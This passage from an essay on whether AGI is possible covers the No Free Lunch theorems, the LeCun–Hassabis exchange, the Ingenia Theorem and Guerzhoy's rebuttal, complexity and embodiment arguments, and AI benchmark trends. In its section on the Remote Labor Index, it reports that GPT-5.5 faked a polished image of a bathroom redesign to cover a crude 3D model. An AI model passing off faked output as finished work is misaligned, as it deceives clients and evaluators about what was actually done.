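| Safe | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Safe | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
| Safe | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Safe | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Safe | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Safe | Wrong | Right |
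| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Each forager is right about four of the eight bushes, and no cleverer rule would do better. Exactly two bushes fit whatever the forager has seen, one with safe large berries and one with poisonous large berries, so any guess is right for only one of them. The score ignores the small and medium berries because the forager already knows about those. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that counting them would reward a learner for merely reproducing its data.

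The theorems rule out a learner that is better than all others at every conceivable problem. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without averaging. For example, for any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, there is a string in which every digit is the opposite of the prediction. The program gets all of this string wrong, while a copy with its answers reversed gets all of it right.

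But the theorems do not rule out a learner that does well in the world we live in, because they average over every possible problem with equal weight. Suppose berries change at most once between safe and poisonous as they get bigger. This excludes two of the eight bushes, the ones where only the medium berries differ from the others. Under this very weak assumption about nature, the sensible forager is right on four of the six remaining bushes, twice as many as the perverse one.

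According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often cite the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that there can be no general-purpose algorithm. The paper proves that a learner can do better than average if simple problems are more common than complicated ones, which is also how Legg and Hutter weight their environments. Favouring simplicity is still a bias, but it isn't tied to any particular subject, and it works for berries, planets or grammar as long as there is some pattern to find.

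David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that no one can prove the world will go on having patterns, and the theorems can be seen as a mathematical version of his point. But this is a poor reason for calling human intelligence narrow, because anyone who stops trusting patterns must also give up the biology that the case for human specialisation relies on. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that ignoring the world's structure would make general intelligence "essentially futile, which contradicts our experience".

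*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that how useful this is to an engineer depends on whether a learner's biases suit the problems it will face. A system meant to do what people do will face problems that are far from a random sample of all possible ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem as a point about resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing. This is a separate argument, and it assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. A child who learns to read makes the effort once and can then use the skill in every subject. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning related tasks together can help, but warn that unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. They doubt that an AI that also folds laundry could match a specialist at protein folding, unless it contained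 specialised parts. They may well be right, but a machine with specialised parts could still do both.

### Hassabis's reply

LeCun repeated his view on a podcast in December 2025, when he called general intelligence "complete BS" and said we are under the illusion that our own intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

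The Decoder reports that Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning, which is the practical lesson of the No Free Lunch theorems. But he argued that a system is general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect he considers human brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any procedure any computer can.

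This is partly right, since anyone who can follow instructions could in principle run a chess engine with pencil and paper, and would then play better than Carlsen. But if the engine examines a million positions a second and a person needs a minute for each, one second of the engine's work would take the person almost two years without sleep. Goldfeder and colleagues reply similarly that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they think is far from obvious, people have so little time, memory and attention that they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

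The Turing machine standard is also too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s would meet it with enough memory, and nobody thinks such a computer has general intelligence. Being able to follow any procedure doesn't mean being able to discover the right one. Hassabis made the much stronger claim that a general system can *learn* anything computable, but the comparison with Turing machines doesn't establish it.

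Hassabis was more persuasive about chess. LeCun had presented it as a game that people are bad at, and Hassabis replied that the amazing thing is that people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering. This is a reason to doubt that abilities shaped by evolution for survival are good only for survival. Being able to do calculus did not help any of our ancestors have more children, but the abilities that evolved for tracking animals and getting along with relatives turned out to work for calculus and many other things.

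Much of the disagreement is about how much time and memory to allow. People with unlimited time and memory could do almost anything a computer can, but in an ordinary lifetime they can do only a tiny part of it. That part still includes most of what people have ever wanted done.

### The weaker sense in which people are general

A more modest claim is that people can handle a wide range of the tasks that come up in human life and can learn new ones, often using tools and writing.

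Goldfeder and colleagues argue that such claims are circular, because people define generality in human terms and then hold humans up as the model of it. They apply this argument both to the claim that an educated adult can do many different things and to the claim that humanity can train somebody for almost any job, from medicine to plumbing.

The complaint that it is circular to define AGI by comparison with people is half right. Under that definition, "humans have human breadth" is empty, but "this machine has human breadth" is a substantial claim that could easily be false. The definition is no more circular than the old definition of the metre as the length of a particular metal bar in France. Nobody learned anything by measuring that bar, but people could still use it to measure everything else.

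It is also meaningful to say that people can learn things evolution did not prepare them for. Writing is only about five thousand years old, but most children can learn it. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues mention as something animals do and people can't do well, is another example. Some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongue and listening for the echo, and engineers have built sonar.

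Much of what looks like the generality of the human mind belongs to large groups of people who can write things down. A sailor who reads a sonar screen has not become better at hearing echoes, and no single engineer could build a 747 from nothing. So it matters a great deal whether AI is compared with one adult with access to a library, who can learn any of thousands of trades but has time for only a few, or with all of humanity, which practises all of them at once.

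Goldfeder and colleagues are closer to this view than their rhetoric suggests. They want research to aim at fast adaptation to useful tasks, and they describe people as having "an incredible ability to adapt and specialize", though only within the range for which humans evolved. LeCun has since argued that someone shows real intelligence by solving a new problem without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. People can handle far more new problems than any other animal can, though they are not good at all of them.

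### General relative to which tasks?

The phrase "the tasks that come up in human life" doesn't specify which tasks those are or how much each one counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be called general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, how the results are scored, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use.

His formal definition of AGI has nine requirements, including learning within a task, transferring skills between tasks, and knowing how reliable one's own answers are. The requirement of breadth is

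$$\mathbb{P}_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Here μ is the distribution of tasks (which tasks occur and how often), and τ is a task drawn at random from μ. Π is the score that agent A gets on τ within its resource budget B, θ is the pass mark, and δ is the share of tasks the agent may fail. With δ = 0.2, the agent must pass at least 80% of the tasks that come up.

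Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares a distribution that contains only one task, which the agent does well, with another that contains only one task, which it does badly. This is disappointing because neither distribution tests breadth.

A fairer example shows that the conclusion is still right. Suppose a system passes 95% of office tasks and 30% of manual ones, and must pass 80% overall to count as broad. It passes 88.5% if nine tasks in ten are office tasks, but only 62.5% if half are. Both mixtures reasonably describe some people's work.

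Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy it, but his proof does not support this. The proof adds a task that the agent fails, and that task has to make up more than the tolerated share of failures. If an agent fails 1% of its tasks and the limit is 5%, any change that affects less than four percentage points of the distribution leaves it within the limit. Only an agent already at the limit can lose its generality through an arbitrarily small change. A related theorem says that no agent is robust if some disturbance harms its results on even a few tasks, but its proof works only when the tolerated share of failures is zero.

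Majumdar also proves that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task. He takes this to mean that no kind of AGI can be independent of the distribution. But by the same theorem, a system that passed *every* task on a list would pass however often each task came up, so its success wouldn't depend on the distribution. Passing every task is hopeless if the list covers everything a computer could be asked to do. It is very demanding, but not obviously impossible, if the list covers only the cognitive tasks that a typical adult can do.

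Majumdar himself would reject such a list as a definition of general intelligence. He calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, because people differ so much in their abilities, education and tools. But sociological comparisons can be precise. For example, a government can measure whether a school's pupils read as well as the national average once it has chosen a test and a sample.

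### Generality as a matter of degree

If generality comes in degrees, people can be more general than something else without being able to do everything. Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of tasks. If "can do" means reaching a modest standard, an adult who plays chess can do everything Deep Blue can and thousands of other things. She is at least as general as Deep Blue under any distribution of tasks, and more general under any that includes any of those other things.

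The weights given to different tasks matter when a person and a machine can each do things the other can't, as is usual with modern AI. A language model may be able to prove theorems that most adults couldn't follow, but without a body it can't load a dishwasher. Whether it is broader than a person depends on how much mathematics and housework count.

So LeCun's argument succeeds against the idea of unlimited generality. It also gives good reason not to treat the human range as a natural boundary, because plenty of useful tasks lie outside it. It is a much weaker objection to the goal of building a machine that can do what people can do, since that goal doesn't require people to be general in any deep sense. LeCun told Manyika that he disagreed with "the word general". In the same conversation he said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains,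 so he evidently considers that description meaningful.

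## Arguments that human thinking cannot be fully replicated

LeCun is confident that machines can match people, and the simplest reason to agree is that brains are physical systems, made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. Some arrangement of matter can therefore do whatever a person can do, and no known law of physics requires that arrangement to be biological. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) quotes Pennachin and Goertzel, who wrote that physical laws rule out a perpetual motion machine, but that AGI "appears by all known science to be quite possible".

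This argument supports replication as well as functional matching, because a sufficiently exact artificial brain would think as the original does and get the same results. It does not show that the machine could be a digital computer. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no Turing machine could do what human minds do. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern truths that a given set of mathematical rules cannot prove. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto notes that Penrose still allows the mind to be a computational process of some other kind. If Penrose is right, engineers would need a different sort of device. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has considered several arguments that parts of thinking are uncomputable and finds none convincing.

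The argument also doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine soon, at an affordable cost, or with present methods. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how nuclear fusion powers the Sun, but they couldn't tell from this when anyone would build a fusion power station or what its electricity would cost. The hard part of building a thinking machine may be finding the design, which took evolution billions of years. The running cost may be less of an obstacle, since a brain uses only about 20 watts.

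### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues claim to prove that nobody can use machine learning to find, in a realistic time, a program that thinks like a human. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program exists, and they allow that it might run quickly. But they argue that finding it is intractable, meaning that the resources the search needs grow too fast as situations become more complicated.

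Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, the number of bits needed to describe the situation. For a situation that takes a hundred bits to describe, a method that needs *n*<sup>3</sup> steps finishes in a million steps, while one that needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would take a computer that does a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

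Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a humanlike AI and works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation (a friend says her dog has died) with something a person might do in it (say "I'm so sorry"), both coded as strings of 0s and 1s. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

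The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

$$\epsilon(n) \;\le\; \Pr\big(A(s) \in B_s\big) \;-\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|}$$

- *s* is a situation that takes at most *n* bits to describe. It comes from the distribution D, which determines which situations occur, how often, and what people do in them.
- *A*(*s*) is what the program does in that situation.
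- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. The fraction |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| is therefore the score that a program would get by acting at random.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat random behaviour.

Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(*n*). Both δ(*n*) and ε(*n*) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

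This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to any remark, and a person might plausibly give ten of them. A program that replies at random sounds human 1% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, Ingenia's program has to sound human 1.01% of the time.

### The Ingenia Theorem

One way to show that a problem is hard is to show that anyone who could solve it could also solve another problem that is known to be hard. Computer scientists call this a reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing in particular to do with people. Somebody supplies examples, each consisting of a string of *n* bits and a label that is either 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

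1. Some efficient program of size at most *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
2. No program of size at most *k* predicts the label with a probability greater than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$$

Here δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the δ(*n*) above. If *n* is 10,000 and δ is one half, the second term is 1/2<sup>100</sup>, so the best program does no better in practice than tossing a coin.

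The problem is to say which of the two is true. This is hard, even though perfect prediction and coin tossing are very different, because the solver sees only the examples and has to find the program, if there is one. Labels that come from a good cipher look random to anyone who doesn't have the key. Someone who has tried a billion programs without success can't conclude that there is nothing to find, because more than 10<sup>30</sup> programs are at most 100 bits long.

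Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it. Van Rooij and colleagues use Hirahara's result to establish that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard.

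The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to M, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. Set the limit *K* equal to *k*.
3. M returns a program. Test the program on new examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M works only once in a hundred attempts, 500 attempts will still include a success more than 99% of the time.
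5. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

The answer will almost always be correct. If a perfect program exists, M will eventually return one that beats chance, because that is what solving AI-by-Learning means. If no program of the right size beats chance, M can't return one. So M would provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. But that problem is supposed to have no fast solution, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

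They conclude that companies are wrong to call AGI inevitable, and that any system engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only in undemanding tests. They also reject the idea of building a mind piece by piece. If engineers could quickly model each ability and quickly join the models, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. Van Rooij went further in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, calling the creation of AGI with human-level cognition "impossible".

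AI-by-Learning concerns only what a program does, so a sound proof would count against functional matching as well as replication. It applies less exactly to functional matching, because Ingenia's program has to do what people do, whether or not they do it well. A brilliant chess move by Stockfish would not count if no person would ever play it. The formal problem also gives Ingenia only examples of behaviour, so it does not cover engineers who copy a brain from a detailed scan.

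### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the main error in the second step of the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof they give M examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, whose labels could be the output of a cipher. A method might learn human behaviour very well and still be useless with ciphers, so there is no reason to expect M to work on these examples.

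In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work with this requirement. But the requirement makes M a method for learning any pattern that a computer can efficiently produce, and researchers have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns are unlearnable. The proof therefore leaves open whether a method could learn the particular patterns in human thinking.

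Guerzhoy argues that the proof would also rule out things computers can already do. It uses no facts about human behaviour, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is impossible, although a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. It would even show that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is impossible, which a program can do by averaging the brightness of the pixels.

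The error is common in reasoning about hard problems. Suppose a host has to seat guests at two tables and meet a list of demands such as "Ann at the first table, or Bob at the second". Nobody knows a fast method that works for every list if each demand can mention three guests, but there is one if each demand mentions at most two. So a particular host may have no trouble even though the general problem is hard. Similarly, human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary data lack. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly produce grammatical sentences.

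Like the No Free Lunch theorems, the Ingenia Theorem concerns learners that face arbitrary problems. When problems have structure, a learner with a suitable inductive bias can take advantage of it. The ImageNet network, for example, succeeded partly because its design favoured the sorts of patterns that occur in natural images. Guerzhoy doesn't count the omission of inductive bias as a separate mistake in the proof, but thinks that any repaired version would have to deal with it. No one has proved that the right biases for AGI will never be found, though this may be true.

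Van Rooij and colleagues also call their result a lower bound, arguing that real engineers have messier data than Ingenia does and so face a harder problem. Guerzhoy replies that they made Ingenia's problem easier in some ways but harder in another, because Ingenia must succeed on every distribution.

They do place one restriction on the distribution, which is that a computer must be able to generate examples from it quickly. This is plausibly true of human behaviour if the brain is an efficient computer. Guerzhoy reports that van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant, but it excludes very little, because a computer can also quickly generate endless gibberish that no human would utter.

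*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's rebuttal in 2026. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, van Rooij and Guest repeat that scaling AI up to human-level thought is intractable, and add that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI this way. They do not answer the objection about the distribution.

Guerzhoy suggests an answer they could have given. People can carry out any procedure with pencil and paper, so human behaviour presumably includes the output of some ciphers, and nobody can learn a good cipher from its output. Guerzhoy sees several problems with this answer. If the examples include the person's working, the cipher may be easy to learn. If they leave out the working and the secret key, the cipher is unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. And most of the complicated procedures people carry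 out have already been written as programs. One could add that people can't learn ciphers from their output either, so a machine that fails to do so is no worse than they are. People also spend so little of their lives encrypting messages by hand that a program could get all of these cases wrong and still meet Ingenia's standard.

The theorem's standard is so low that existing systems seem to meet it. Almost every possible string of a hundred letters is gibberish, so a program that chose strings at random would practically never give a humanlike reply. A chatbot that gave one to a tenth of the remarks it received would beat chance by nearly ten percentage points. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that existing systems meet the standard, and cite rigorous tests in which AI behaves differently from people, but a system could make many mistakes and still be far above it. They could reply that the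 theorem concerns what happens as situations get longer without limit, and that today's systems might do no better than chance on much longer ones. However, there is also a limit to how long a situation a person can take in.

Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that, on the usual assumption about NP-hard problems, no fast method can learn every efficiently produced pattern, but not that human behaviour is among the patterns such a method would miss. Guerzhoy has not shown, and does not claim to have shown, that human behaviour is learnable. Both sides agree that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

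In the 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If no physical process could tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then either NP-hard problems are easy or something extremely unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. This is a reason to doubt that producing intelligence is always intractable, but it doesn't quite apply to Ingenia, who has to match the behaviour of one particular species, whereas evolution could have produced any animal with language. A process that is tractable for a whole planet over billions of years may also still be far too slow for a company.

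### Same results, different workings

Van Rooij and colleagues have a better argument about replication, which does not depend on their theorem. Two people can sort a shuffled pack of cards in different ways. One goes through the pack repeatedly, swapping neighbouring cards that are in the wrong order. The other picks up the cards one at a time and puts each into its proper place in a growing hand. Both finish with the same sorted pack, so someone who sees only the packs before and after can't tell who used which method.

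Many different procedures can produce any given behaviour, and many different physical systems can carry out each procedure. A machine that behaved exactly like a person might therefore think in a completely different way. Psychologists study how people think by timing them on tasks and recording their mistakes. Doing the same with the machine would provide further clues, but these would also fit more than one explanation.

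Correlations between the internals of a neural network and a brain scan do not show that the two work alike. Van Rooij and Guest point out that one can also find correlations between the parts of a digital clock and those of an analogue clock, since both keep time, although they work quite differently. This does not make replication impossible, but it means that engineers could fail or succeed at it without knowing. The argument is not an objection to functional matching.

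### Minds as complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith try to show that no mathematics could ever capture a mind. Rapaport sets out their reasoning roughly like this:

1. AI is the use of mathematics to model what the brain does.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
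4. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

The next state of a complex system of this kind depends on a long history, not just the last step or two, and averages over time and space leave out information that matters. Landgrebe and Smith consider fluid turbulence one of the simplest examples. They think even approximate models of such systems are bound to fail, because the errors grow exponentially.

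Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth premise with evidence for a weaker claim. Their book shows at most that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully. To show that nobody ever could, they would need an impossibility proof like Turing's, which showed that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Instead they say that success would require a bigger revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite even says that such systems are "algorithmic" and that people can understand them.

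The third premise is weaker still. Rapaport distinguishes between simulating a person's behaviour, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulating it, which means going through the same internal steps. Landgrebe and Smith assume that AGI requires emulation, which Rapaport compares to arguing that nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with simulation, because they want a machine that is functionally equivalent to a mind and don't need to recreate the brain.

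A recreated brain wouldn't have to be predictable. Nobody can predict how a pair of dice will land, but a manufacturer can still make another pair that works just as well. Suppose somebody made a perfect copy of your brain. If brains are as sensitive to small disturbances as Landgrebe and Smith believe, you and the copy would soon think different thoughts, because you would see and hear slightly different things. This wouldn't make the copy any less intelligent. The exponential growth of errors is a serious problem for forecasting what a particular person will do, but an AGI doesn't have to match any particular person. As Rapaport says, there is a range of human-level intelligence, and a machine only has to get within it.

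Artificial general intelligence does not have to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. People don't drive that reliably, and Rapaport suggests it is more sensible to ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People get through life with very incomplete models of the world, and they would be overwhelmed if they tried to take account of everything.

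Fodor's best-known argument against computational theories of the mind runs into a similar difficulty. When something happens, a thinker has to work out which of its beliefs to change, and in principle any belief might be relevant to any other. Solving this "frame problem" exactly is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy notes that nobody claims people always solve it exactly, so a machine may manage with rough guesses, as people do.

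Landgrebe and Smith also made the testable claim that it was impossible even to begin collecting the enormous amounts of data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Rapaport observed in July 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he agreed that it didn't understand what it was saying. That reservation matters if the definition of AGI requires understanding, but for functional matching the relevant point is that engineers had collected the data and the network had learned from them.

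The argument from complexity is therefore an objection to a very strict kind of replication, in which the copy has to follow a particular original indefinitely. It becomes an objection to functional matching only when combined with the third premise. Rapaport's reply leaves open how good an incomplete model of the world must be before a machine that relies on it can cope as well as a person, so it doesn't prove that AGI is possible.

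### Bodies and know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus started criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to build intelligence out of explicit rules. He argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words. Most cyclists, for example, can't correctly explain how they stay upright. On this view, people acquire such knowledge by having a body, a childhood and a culture, and a computer has none of these. If Dreyfus was right, the Dartmouth conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be precisely described was wrong.

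He was largely right about explicit rules. No one has written down a satisfactory set of rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, but neural networks learned to do it from examples. Tacit knowledge is much less of an obstacle to a machine that can learn from what people do than to programmers who have to describe what they know.

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's argument in 2020 with this development in mind. Fjelland granted that machine learning had produced impressive narrow systems, but argued that general intelligence remained out of reach because computers are not in the world. They don't grow up among people or deal with things as people do, so in his view they lack the understanding that people gain that way.

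One obvious reply is to let computers interact with the world. Turing suggested in 1950 that engineers might educate a machine as if it were a child, and Rapaport thinks that an AGI might have to grow up in human society. A robot with cameras and hands can learn from its own mistakes, so Fjelland's argument applies mainly to programs that have no contact with their surroundings. Another obvious reply is that people learn a great deal second-hand. Someone blind from birth can know that ripe tomatoes are red and that red clashes with pink, because sighted people talk about colours.

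Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, has a stricter idea of embodiment, which a robot with cameras would not satisfy. An organism has to keep itself alive in surroundings that could kill it, and Bruiger thinks this is why anything matters to it. Its cells also maintain themselves, whereas a self-repairing machine might be made of parts that can't repair themselves. Organisms evolved this way through the deaths of countless individuals, and an equivalent process for robots would mean building and destroying many generations of them. Bruiger doubts that this is feasible. If it were, the resulting robots would have their own goals, which might conflict with those of their makers.

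Bruiger believes that AGI requires all this because a machine that isn't an artificial organism is only a tool, and its intelligence belongs to its designer. Chollet has a similar view of chess programs, though for a different reason. But most definitions of AGI do not require a machine to care whether it survives. The "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's Charter could be ones that work without supervision. Bruiger points out that a baseball pitcher and a pitching machine do the same thing only under a very loose description. That is true, but both send the batter a ball to hit.

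This version of the argument therefore counts against replication, especially for someone who agrees with Pennachin and Goertzel that an AGI should have its own worries and feelings, since a machine with nothing to lose might have nothing to worry about. The argument counts against functional matching only if people can do some tasks *because* things matter to them, and no machine could do those tasks another way. Bruiger leaves open how far an AI could meet the standard of human-level general intelligence without in effect being an organism.

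Fjelland's version could be a problem for functional matching, because a system that lacked practical understanding would give wrong answers and drop things. Guerzhoy interprets a related argument by LeCun, that language models lack an internal model of the world, as a claim about what they can learn from text alone. A large enough neural network could probably represent such a model, but text may not contain enough information to produce one. Whether text is sufficient may depend on the task. A written account of an operation may be enough for a machine to pass a surgery exam but not to perform the operation.

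## Arguments from steady progress, and what the trends show

Even if no known law or theorem rules out AGI, engineers may not be getting any closer to it. Many people think the charts of AI progress show that they are. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The measured abilities of AI systems have risen steadily for years.
2. Nothing known is about to stop the rise.
3. What machines still can't do is more of the same kind of thing they have already learned to do.
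4. So if developers carry on, machines will reach human breadth.

The first premise is largely true, and the second is reasonable for the next few years. Most of the disagreement is about the third, because results on a measure can keep improving indefinitely without any progress toward something it doesn't measure.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark is no use for tracking progress over many years, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, borrowed the method from exam design, where it helps examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty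 *D* and a steepness α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Epoch's researchers look for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks those two were tested on.

For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%. By Epoch's estimate in September 2026, the best capability score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that rate, the best model would score 80% on this benchmark a year later, 94% after two years and 98.5% after three. Progress would seem to be slowing, although capability was rising at a constant rate.

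Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score was above trend, and the trend had become steeper in late 2024, when developers began to release models that reason before they answer. Bogaart and colleagues add that Fable's score is only one data point.

The index compares models with each other, so it doesn't show how far any of them is from the breadth of human ability. It also combines uneven abilities into a single number. GPT-6 Astra led the index at one point, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

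### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to the economic definitions of AGI. According to The Decoder, the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, collected from 358 freelancers. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one client who wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring, with a differently cut stone and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

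Human evaluators decide whether each result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects that pass. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

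Scores rose partly because the models improved and partly because the Center for AI Safety improved the harness, the software through which a model works. By mid-2026 each agent had more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. These changes probably make the test fairer, because human freelancers also use professional software, but the early and late scores come from somewhat different set-ups.

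Judging the work is also hard. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it passed about as many projects by older models as human evaluators did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one of them, a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and operating such programs is one of AI agents' weakest skills. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking relative progress.

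### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a task takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

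This number, which people often misread, refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on every one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

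Few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of what she was given, so METR also reads the curve at 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file. The last column here gives the ratio between them:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
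| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

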